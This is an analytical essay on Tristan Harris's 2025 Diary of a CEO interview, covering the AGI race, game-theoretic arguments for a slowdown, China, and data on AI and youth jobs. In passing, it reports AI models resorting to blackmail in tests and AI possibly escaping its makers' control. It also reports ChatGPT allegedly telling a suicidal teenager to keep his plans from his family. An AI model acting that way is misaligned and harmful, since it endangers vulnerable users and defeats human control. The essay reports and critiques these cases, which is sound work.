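# Tristan Harris on The Diary of a CEO, November 2025: the AI race, jobs and the "narrow path"

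## The interview and how Harris argues in it

Tristan Harris is a technology ethicist who became known for warning about social media and now warns about artificial intelligence. He is the guest in *AI Expert* (2025), an interview of 2 hours and 23 minutes that Steven Bartlett published on his podcast, The Diary Of A CEO, on 27 November 2025. Its full title is "AI Expert: We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! We Need To Start Protesting!" Harris argues that competition is driving companies and countries towards AI they cannot control, that people will lose their work as a result, and with it their political influence, and that a different course is still possible.

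Harris worked on how technology competes for attention before he turned to AI. After studying computer science at Stanford, he founded Apture, a company whose widget let readers get background on a topic without leaving the web page. He tells Bartlett that the news publishers who used it cared only about whether it kept people on the site longer. Google bought Apture, and Harris joined the Gmail team. In 2013 he wrote a slide deck of some 130 pages, "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users Attention", and sent it to about 50 friends for comment. By his account, 500 people had it open at once the next day, and Google kept him on as a design ethicist. He went on to co-found Time Well Spent, the movement he represented in Stanford eCorner's *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), and the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that tries to align technology with people's interests.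 The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* made him famous; according to the Milken Institute, a think tank, more than 150 million people have seen it. He says he did not think AI like ChatGPT was worth worrying about until the last two or three years. He and a co-founder of the Center gave a talk about it, "The AI Dilemma", in 2023.

The fullest public transcript of the interview, for The Diary of a CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), often swaps the two speakers' names, so readers have to judge from the content of a line who said it. For example, it attributes to Harris a complaint that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, won't come on "my podcast".

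Harris uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that can do all the mental work a person can do, including marketing, illustration and programming. He insists that the companies' real aim is to build this, and that the chatbots are incidental. He argues that an advance in rocketry does nothing for medicine, but an advance in general intelligence would speed up every field at once, because every field depends on human thinking to make progress.

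Recursive self-improvement happens when AI speeds up AI research itself. Harris describes how human researchers at a company like OpenAI read the latest papers, think of an improvement, write the code, run the experiment and check whether the model got better. If an AI could do each of those steps, the company could run a hundred million copies of it, and the improved model would do the next round of research. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which don't invent better nuclear weapons. People in the industry call the resulting surge a "fast takeoff", and Harris thinks the prospect of one explains why the companies care so much about programming, since the sooner AI can program, the sooner it can do AI research.

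Harris argues that social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, and that it went badly. The newer systems work on language, and since code, law and a voice on the telephone are all language, he says they can affect everything that depends on those. In his account, the companies want AGI because the first to have it would gain an economic, scientific and military lead over everyone else, and they consider every side effect small by comparison. Yet AI models already misbehave in tests, even resorting to blackmail, so he thinks the winner of the race would have a system it couldn't control. Harris therefore wants the leading powers to agree on limits, as governments did over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and to build narrow AI instead, meaning AI for one kind of task such as tutoring or farming. He also argues that AGI would take over mental labour in general, that its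 owners would have little reason to share the proceeds, and that people whose labour nobody needs would lose their political leverage too. After long discussions of chatbots as companions and of how society might have repaired social media, he describes two bad endings, chaos if everybody holds this power unchecked and dystopia if a few do. The "narrow path" lies between them and is unrelated to narrow AI. He finishes by asking for laws, votes, treaties and a mass movement.

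### What the title and the show notes promise

The "2 years" in the title is the low end of a range of other people's estimates, not Harris's own forecast. When Bartlett asks whether AGI will come, Harris says that he thinks so, that "it's not clear how long it will take", and that most people in the industry expect it in two to ten years, which means between late 2027 and late 2035. The title omits the high end and turns an expectation about AGI into a deadline for "everything".

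The show notes go further and say Harris explains how AI "could trigger a global collapse by 2027" and "will take 99% of jobs" by 2030. He never mentions 2027 or 99% in the interview, and 2030 comes up only as the date by which China wants to lead the world in AI. The notes also advertise an explanation of why technology executives are quietly meeting to prepare for chaos, but the closest the conversation comes to this is a joke about room in Sam Altman's bunker.

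Both figures had appeared in nearly the same words twelve weeks earlier, in the notes to The Diary of a CEO's episode *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025). The guest was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer science professor who works on AI safety. At least the 99% figure can be traced to him, since Fortune (2025) reported his prediction that AI and humanoid robots would replace 99% of work within five years. The most likely explanation is that someone on the show reused the old notes for Harris.

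Fortune then attributed the 2027 date to Harris. Its February article *AI could trigger a global jobs market collapse by 2027* (Angelo, 2026) presented the collapse, now confined to the jobs market, as a warning from the "former Google ethicist". The article quotes Harris a good deal, but he doesn't say this in any of the quotations. It also reports that he predicted the AI build-out could hinder growth "unless there's a massive political backlash". In the interview, Bartlett had just doubted that American politics would make much progress on AI in the next couple of years, and the phrase describes what might prove him wrong.

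The proposal to protest seems to be Bartlett's. Around the two-hour mark he asks what he, or anyone, should do today. After a pause somebody says "I think we need to protest", and Harris answers that he thinks it will come to that. In the transcript with speaker names, the proposal is Bartlett's. A machine transcript of The Diary Of CEO's *AI Expert* has times but no names, so it can't confirm who spoke. Still, Harris's words read as a reply to someone else, and about eight minutes earlier Bartlett apparently wondered whether people would feel enough pain "to protest, to march in the streets".

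Harris's own proposals are more moderate. He wants people to vote only for politicians who treat AI as a top-tier issue, and to press for an agreement between the major powers, safety rules for AI companions and mandatory testing. But he says this will take "a massive public movement", and that the first step is to send the video to the ten most powerful people one knows. Bartlett took up that last suggestion by offering each listener a personal link that would count how many people they got to watch, and merchandise to those who spread the episode fastest.

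### The incentive argument

Harris's forecasts rest on a rule that he credits to the investor Charlie Munger: "show me the incentive and I will show you the outcome". He asks what the people who build a technology are rewarded for, and what the world would look like if they did very well by that measure. He expects that world to come about even if the builders sincerely want a different one. His example is Instagram, whose founders, friends of his from Stanford, wanted people to share small moments such as a bike ride to the bakery, but ended up competing for attention like everyone else. Harris grants that a technology could go in any direction, but claims that we can work out the probable one from the incentives.

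Harris thinks the reward in AI goes to whoever reaches AGI first. So he expects companies to take every shortcut, neglect safety research and ignore the jobs they destroy, and he says "there is no arguing with that."

The rule that incentives predict outcomes works best where one reward dominates, and companies usually face several. A firm that sells AI to hospitals and banks also loses money when the product misbehaves, and courts and regulators can add to those losses. Harris relies on this when he asks for liability laws, which are meant to change what is profitable. Even where the rule gets the direction right, we can't use it to predict how far things will go or how soon, so neither 2027 nor 99% follows from the fact that companies profit from being first.

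The rule fits the episode itself rather well. A podcast depends on its audience, so one would expect a deadline in the title and prizes for sharing, even from a host who sounds as genuinely worried as Bartlett does.

Harris's main evidence is social media. When someone swipes to the next video on TikTok, he says, a large computer system compares what billions of other people have watched and predicts which clip will keep this person scrolling. He calls such a system a narrow, misaligned AI, meaning that it does one thing and that thing isn't what its users would want for themselves. He says he could see in 2013 where this would lead, because a company that sells attention succeeds when the public is addicted, lonely and polarized. He has made much the same case for years. In an interview with Goldman Sachs he said that people are "worth more when we're addicted, distracted, polarized", and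 in evidence to the UK Parliament he drew on his childhood as a magician, which taught him that whoever controls people's attention can control their choices. He tells Bartlett that this "very simple baby AI" was enough to break democracy and to produce the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime. He is implicitly asking what a far more capable AI would do under an equally bad incentive.

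Researchers dispute how much of that harm social media caused. It is hard to tell whether heavy use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more, and political division has causes that predate the news feed. The objection isn't new to Harris, since "justified concerns vs. moral panics" was on the agenda in an earlier podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*. Bartlett doesn't raise it, and in his introduction he credits Harris with "correctly predicting the dangers" of social media, as though the question were settled.

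This weakens some parts of the analogy more than others. Companies that live on attention did build products to hold it, but only that part can be predicted from their incentives. Whether society then fragments depends on how people respond to the products. If the damage turns out to be modest, Harris was right about the products but overestimated their consequences, and we should trust his account of AI's consequences less too. If he is right about the damage, he deserves credit for a real prediction, since the slide deck dates from 2013. But it is one prediction, and a fair test would also count the cases where a strong incentive did not lead to the expected result.

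Harris gives such a case himself. Manufacturers had every reason to keep selling the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments stopped them. Harris would say that the governments changed the incentive, and that he is asking for the same thing. He imagines a history in which a lawsuit on the scale of the tobacco cases had forced social media companies to stop building their business on maximizing engagement. He sees the beginnings of this in the suits against Meta by roughly 40 American attorneys general and in Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. That answer is reasonable, but it means the rule predicts only what will happen if nobody steps in, not whether anybody will.

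AI companions are his second and more recent precedent. These are chatbots that people treat as friends, therapists or partners. Where social media companies raced for attention, Harris says, chatbot makers race for attachment. Most people will settle on one chatbot, and the more someone confides in it, the better it can tailor its answers and the harder it is to leave. So the maker gains when the user grows closer to the product, and gains again when the user drifts away from other chatbots and other people. Bartlett adds a survey in which 42% of high-school students said that they or someone they knew had used AI as a companion. (One user can have many acquaintances, so the share who do it themselves is probably a good deal lower.)

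Harris dwells on the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began by using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it, and died by suicide. According to Harris, when Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT told him not to, and to share this only in their conversation. Harris is not a neutral source on the case, because his organization, the Center for Humane Technology, advised on the resulting lawsuit.

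A single case can show that such an exchange is possible, but not how common such exchanges are or whether competition for users caused this one. A chatbot trained to please might give the same reply without anyone wanting to cut a boy off from his family, and Harris agrees that the companies "don't intend for this to happen". His argument doesn't depend on their intent, but it does depend on their profiting from the attachment, and he has less evidence for that than he has with social media. He concedes that chatbot makers did not yet rely on advertising, and points instead to users who will pay more as they come to depend on the product, and to the user numbers that companies show their investors.

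## Why Harris thinks companies and countries race, and whether they can stop

Harris calls AGI a "power pump" because it would give its owner an economic, scientific and military lead. Computers already beat the best human players at chess, Go and StarCraft, and he asks what an equal advantage would be worth in a military campaign over Taiwan. The same ability would let a company outmanoeuvre its competitors, break into their networks, or trade shares better than anyone else's program.

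The lead would also compound once AI did the research, and Harris adds that AI can help design chips, generate training data and run supply chains. People who believe this will expect whoever comes second to stay second. He says they reason that if someone with worse values gets there first, "I will be forever a slave to their future".

The last step is the belief that someone will build AGI no matter what. If the builders and their investors all believe this, each has a reason to go ahead, and together they make it come true. Harris says Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AI, and Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he didn't trust OpenAI. Each supposedly safer company added another competitor to the race.

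Harris told Bartlett that AI writes 70 to 90% of the code at the AI labs. Amodei was less specific in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writing that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to producing most of the code at major AI companies. Writing code is only part of AI research, though. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against confusing it with everything a software engineer does, and he thought AI might be one or two years away from building its successor on its own. So AI was already helping to build its successors, but people were still involved.

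There is less evidence that the leader pulls away. According to *China is running multiple AI races*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. A leader could still pull away once AI can do AI research on its own. But Harris's argument requires only that the people spending the money believe this will happen, and he is careful to put it that way.

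### Why fear alone doesn't stop a race

In July 2026, Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing view among American AI developers that progress might soon make a slowdown necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the race is, as an example with invented numbers shows.

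Suppose two sides each choose to race or to hold back. If no catastrophe happens, each side gets:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Race** | +10 | 0 on average |
| **Hold back** | +4 | −10 |

If anyone races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with −100 instead. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*. That is more than the +4 from joint restraint only if *p* is below about 5.5%. Below that figure, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will race even if it fully trusts the other to hold back.

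When the chance of catastrophe is above 5.5%, a side does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but it still does best to race if its rival races. Against a rival that races, racing is worth −100*p* and holding back is worth −10 − 90*p*, which is worse unless catastrophe is certain. The rival has already created the danger, so a side that holds back faces the same danger and also loses the race. Two governments could therefore both race despite being terrified of AI, because each expects the other to race.

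Each side needs some assurance that the other will hold back, but it needs less when the race is more dangerous. With *p* at 10%, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 64% likely to do so. At 20%, a one-in-three chance is enough. The example also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. If one racer creates a 10% risk and two create more than 19%, a side does better to stay out even when the other races. That would support Harris's argument, since he thinks competition makes everybody cut corners.

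He also thinks some leaders see the catastrophe as less bad than it is. He says everyone would lose a nuclear war and knows it, but a leader who believes AI will replace humanity anyway may take some pride in having built the "digital God" that replaced it. If such a leader scores the catastrophe at only −20, racing alone is worth 10 − 30*p* to him, and he prefers joint restraint only when the risk exceeds 20%.

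### The co-founder who would take the gamble

Harris's evidence about these motives comes from private conversations. A friend who had interviewed people at the top of the AI companies told him that, when pressed, they fall back on determinism, then say that digital life will inevitably replace biological life, and finally that this would be good. Harris also describes a co-founder of one of the most powerful companies who, weighing a 20% chance that everybody dies against an 80% chance of utopia, said he "would clearly accelerate and go for the utopia".

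Harris doesn't name the co-founder and apparently didn't hear the remark himself, since he introduces it as one of the private conversations that people he and Bartlett know have had. Bartlett replies that he has heard the same thing "almost verbatim" from a successful friend, who had been talking to the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". Both stories may go back to a single remark, so the second may not confirm the first. The co-founder may also have expected a rival to take the same gamble even if he declined. In that case he would be racing because others are, which is less monstrous than preferring a 20% chance of extinction to safety.

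Company leaders' public statements are alarming even without the anecdote. Amodei has publicly put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which is higher than the figure in the anecdote, although "really badly" need not mean extinction. However, he doesn't accept that he is rolling dice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of disaster is not fixed and depends on how people build and govern AI. According to Harris, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that in the worst case he would "prefer to be there when it happens".

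One insider has since made the accusation under his own name. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). So the public record supports Harris's claim that people who see a grave risk carry on regardless. Harris has little beyond the unnamed sources to support his claim that some of them would find extinction bearable.

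### If America slows down, will China win?

Bartlett gives Harris the industry's standard reply, that if America slows down, China will get to AGI first and "we're going to be their lapdog". Amodei made a much fuller case for staying ahead in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that China is second only to the United States in AI, and that its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but an army of drones wouldn't. Other countries could defend themselves only with comparable AI. Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would still deter an attacker whose AI could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He also wrote that if democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", since nobody has a meaningful way to enforce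 a halt.

He did think a slight moderation was possible. He argued that democracies should refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would hold it back for a few years, and then use that lead to build AI more carefully. The policy would also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the argument but doesn't refute it.

Harris replies that people who argue this way agree that the AI now being built is uncontrollable, but then, without noticing, imagine China building a controllable one. He says China would be building "the same uncontrollable AI", and that its Communist Party cares about survival and control more than anything else. He doesn't see why the Party would want uncontrollable AI any more than Washington would.

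This argument works against anyone who thinks AI is certain to escape its makers. Amodei thinks only that it might. If he is right, it might also stay obedient to an autocrat, and both dangers are real. An AI could be obedient enough to run a surveillance state years before anyone builds one that could escape. A government that fears losing control may still race if it likes the odds, as Harris says American executives do.

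Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, makes a better version of the objection. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asks why we should assume that the United States will still control it. Amodei's argument needs the lead to be decisive and the leader to keep control, but the more powerful AI has to be to make a lead decisive, the harder it is to be confident that the leader will keep control. This is a problem for the argument even if AI isn't certain to be uncontrollable.

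Harris also says that China isn't really in this race. Citing a New York Times article by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, he says the country applies AI to government services, education and manufacturing. Brookings largely supports him. Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, getting people to adopt their models, and building AI into cars, phones and robots, and the government is pushing AI into industry, schools and health care through its "AI Plus" programme. Meanwhile, four American companies alone announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

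But the same commentary attributes this partly to necessity, because Chinese firms have less money and American export controls limit their access to chips. A country that pursues practical uses because it lacks money and chips may change its priorities once it has them. Chinese firms are also rushing to build world-class general models, and Brookings names Eddie Wu of Alibaba and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, as leaders who do talk about AGI. Harris cites DeepSeek's place inside the WeChat app as an example of practical AI, but elsewhere he imagines its chief executive building the AI that wipes out humanity.

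So China is racing toward AGI less than American companies suggest, but more than Harris suggests. American developers also say that some Chinese labs train their models on the output of American models. Brookings thinks this explains only part of those labs' progress, but to the extent that it does, slower progress on the leading American models would slow China too.

### What earlier agreements prove

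Harris's favourite precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone agreement, which he presents as a case where people agreed once the science was clear. It also helped that manufacturers could make substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. Harris suggests narrow AI as a substitute for AGI, and it may be enough to improve schools and farms. But it would not provide the military lead that he says makes countries race.

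Nuclear arms control is a closer parallel, because the rivals limited weapons they valued. Harris says the film *The Day After*, shown on Soviet television in 1987, helped lead to the "first" arms control talks between Reagan and Gorbachev. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. His point about verification is better supported. He says that when nuclear weapons were new, nobody knew that seismic monitoring and satellites would one day let each side check on the other.

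Those tools supplied the assurance described in the payoff example. Harris wants the same for AI and proposes that governments monitor the world's advanced chips as they monitor uranium. He also proposes cryptographic proofs that would let a country prove a fact about its data centres without revealing anything else about them. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, but Chinese labs have become good at getting more out of each one. A fixed number of chips would therefore allow more capable AI every year, and inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit.

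He also cites the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, under which India and Pakistan share a river system, as proof that countries can cooperate on survival even while they fight. He says the treaty "lasted for 60 years", and it did outlast several wars. But he doesn't mention that India suspended it in April 2025, seven months before the interview, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir.

His example involving the United States and China is much narrower. He recalls that the Chinese leadership asked the Biden administration to put AI risk on the agenda, and that the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command. In the resulting statement, from November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is worth having, but it gave neither country a way to check on the other and didn't require either to slow any research.

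Bartlett responds with the example of climate change. He remembers his father showing him Al Gore's film about it before he was ten, and says that countries such as China still lacked the economic incentive to cut back. Harris agrees, and calls AI "the hardest coordination challenge that we will ever face". He says that the more central a technology is to an economy, the harder it is to reach agreement on it, and that AI is harder than oil because it also brings scientific and military advantages.

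This concession weakens his argument considerably, because it implies failure under his own rule about incentives. But AI differs from climate change in one way that helps his argument. A country that burns coal passes most of the harm on to others, whereas a country that lost control of its AI would be among the victims. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to hold back, provided it believes the danger is real and can see what the other is doing.

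### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

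Harris later described this as a letter "saying we need to slow down frontier development", in a National News Desk interview that *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026) summarizes. The signatories had made a weaker request, for a working way to slow development if anyone needed it.

But by then their bosses had gone further. On 4 September, the state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws urged the companies in a letter to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Eight days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's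 *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

In January Amodei had called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". By September his sense of urgency had changed, but his position had changed less than this quote suggests. He still wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and in January he had already proposed using that buffer.

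Critics pointed to the AI companies' own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour.

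His test is fair, because people can endorse an essay without committing to anything. Two commitments went further. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety procedures and report incidents, and that Altman promised access too. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Outside evaluators can give rival companies some of the assurance they need about one another, but they can't tell anyone what is happening in a Chinese laboratory.

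That requires governments to talk. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump at first blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. But Axios reported that later in September his administration announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. These steps alone don't let either government inspect the other's laboratories, and they don't oblige either one to slow down.

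## Whether AI will take jobs faster than people can adapt

Harris's argument about jobs applies even if AI stays under human control, provided it costs less than a worker.

Harris rejects the comparison people often make with farmers, lift operators and bank tellers, who found other work when machines took over theirs. A cash machine could replace only a teller, he says, whereas AGI could also learn whatever job the teller moved to next, and learn it faster. He thinks competition will force employers to automate, since a Walmart that kept its staff while its rivals automated would go out of business. He calls the result "NAFTA 2.0", after the 1990s trade agreement that he says brought Americans cheap goods but took their well-paid jobs. He doubts that the owners of the AI would share the proceeds with other countries, and asks whether OpenAI is going to "pay for all of the Philippines" once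 AI takes over the work of answering phones there. He also expects people to lose political power as they lose their work.

Harris expects jobs to survive where people value the human relationship more than the performance of the work. The transcript in The Singju Post (2025) attributes this remark to Bartlett, but it leads straight into a warning against racing to "disrupt a billion jobs", which is clearly Harris's.

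### Why many economists expect slower change

The cash machine supports the other side better than Harris allows. The economist James Bessen found that American banks cut the number of tellers in a typical city branch from about 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks opened over 40% more of them, and the total number of tellers held roughly steady. New kinds of work also appear. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940.

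Adoption also takes time. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, two-thirds were using generative AI early in 2026, but only 31% of those had seen any gain in productivity (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The firms expected larger gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. In a separate survey of the euro area, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster growth in their workforce, but this may only be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

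Two weeks before the Bartlett interview, the writer Tobias Rose-Stockwell raised another objection with Harris, saying that AI helps weaker workers most. There is good evidence for this. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novices. But an employer whose novices work a third faster may employ more of them or fewer. Customer service is one of the occupations in which employment of young Americans has since fallen.

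Harris replies that AGI could do the new jobs too. Economists answer that even if AI is better than people at everything, people will still have work while chips are scarce, because the chips' owners will use them where AI's advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. But that work might not pay decently. If chips become so cheap that an AI can do an hour of someone's work for $2, no employer will pay that person much more than $2 an hour. The two sides disagree mainly about how general AI will become and how soon. History can't settle that, because no earlier machine could learn the new jobs that people moved into.

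### The "13% job loss"

Harris cites one statistic to support his claim that job losses have begun. He tells Bartlett that a Stanford study of payroll data found a "13% job loss" among young college-level workers in AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs where current AI can do many of the tasks.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to July 2025. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Software developers and customer service representatives were among the most exposed, and nursing aides were among the less exposed. From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell by 13% relative to the least exposed group, after adjusting for changes that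 affected a whole firm. The researchers found no comparable gap among older workers.

A relative decline measures how far one group's employment has fallen behind another's, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Suppose exposed jobs go from 100 to 94 while other jobs go from 100 to 108. Exposed jobs are then 13% below where they would be if they had kept pace, but only 6% of them are gone. If exposed jobs had instead grown to 110 and the others to 126, the gap would also be about 13%, with no jobs lost. In the study, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, so Harris's "job loss" is about twice the actual one. The study wasn't limited to college graduates, and the pattern also held in occupations that employ few of them.

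Angelo wrote in Fortune that AI "is causing a 13% decline in jobs" for early-career workers, a causal claim that the researchers had been careful not to make.

But Harris was right that the trend was continuing. Two weeks before the interview came out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had raised the figure to 16%.

### What later data show

The same team's follow-up, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), covers data through June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% a year earlier by the same measure, so it grew by four percentage points. Comparing 19% with the old 13% would overstate the increase as six points.

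They also found no widespread displacement. Employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more of them, and departures fell.

Occupations have often shrunk this way. Most farming families left the land over generations, as children took other work, and relatively few farmers had to retrain in middle age. This is gentler than mass dismissal, so long as there are other jobs. So far, growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample is down by about 2%. But Harris raises a problem that these figures don't capture, which is that law firms that stop hiring junior lawyers because AI does the work better will eventually run short of senior ones, who learned the job as juniors.

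Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement* that they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. An explanation based on interest rates or the pandemic wouldn't predict that. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research which found that it weakens the incentive to hire young people. But when the Stanford team allowed for remote work, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank only from about 18 percentage points to 15.

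Education matters much more, since allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference to about 9 points. A poor job market for graduates in general might explain the half that this adjustment removes. But AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 when the researchers apply their fullest set of controls, and other causes probably explain the earlier declines. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients than in national surveys.

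French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. As in America, departures fell too, and firms that used AI intensively didn't differ significantly from others in total employment. The similar French results make it less likely that the American pattern is an accident of which firms are ADP's clients, but both countries could still share another cause, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

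Canada is the exception. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports a Statistics Canada study in which the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, one would expect hiring to fall more in the exposed jobs. The hiring rate for coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have hired too many people. The study can't rule out a smaller effect of AI, because American tariffs and large swings in immigration disrupted the Canadian job market at the same time and may have hit the less exposed jobs harder.

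Output figures only partly support Harris. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour worked should be much higher. Something like this may be happening in computer programming. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that programming employment has started to fall over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the industry's output keeps rising. But programming is a small part of both economies. Labour's share of American income has also fallen, as Harris would predict, but that decline began around 2000, long before ChatGPT. The share can also fall without job losses when profits boom, so its decline doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

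All of this evidence reflects the AI of 2023 to 2025 more than the AI of late 2026, because employers take time to reorganize around a new tool. It is therefore evidence against the claim that mass job loss has already begun, but much weaker evidence against a forecast about AGI.

### NAFTA, China and "digital immigrants"

Harris says NAFTA sent manufacturing to China and Southeast Asia, but the agreement, which took effect in 1994, covered only the United States, Canada and Mexico. The job losses he refers to came largely from trade with China, which surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The best-known estimate, by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2016), is that Chinese competition eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011.

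That was less than 2% of American employment. Yet in the places that lost their factories, employment and incomes remained depressed well over a decade later. The corrected analogy supports Harris better in some ways, because it shows that cheap goods can reach everybody while the losses fall on a few people who never recover, and that a healthy national total, like the one in the Stanford study, can hide this. But the damage from trade was severe and local, whereas Harris predicts the loss of nearly all mental work, which is far beyond anything in the history of trade.

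Harris also borrows a comparison from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who likens AI to millions of "digital immigrants" of Nobel Prize ability who work for less than the minimum wage. Harris concludes that anyone worried about immigration should worry far more about AI. He could have strengthened his case by adding that immigrants create jobs as well as fill them, because they rent homes and buy food. An AI system needs chips and electricity, and the rest of what it earns goes to its owners. Its customers save money that they can spend elsewhere, but how much they save depends on how fiercely AI companies compete on price. If several companies sell nearly equal models, most of the benefit will go to customers. The owners will keep it only if one company pulls well ahead, which Harris says the companies expect.

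### Who would share the money, and who would make them

Bartlett raises universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and suggests that it would be affordable if AI made goods ten times cheaper. Harris says the maths "gets very confusing", and asks why the people who had gathered the wealth would give it away. Bartlett says, "We just have to tax them." Harris doubts that governments could, because trillion-dollar companies would lobby them heavily.

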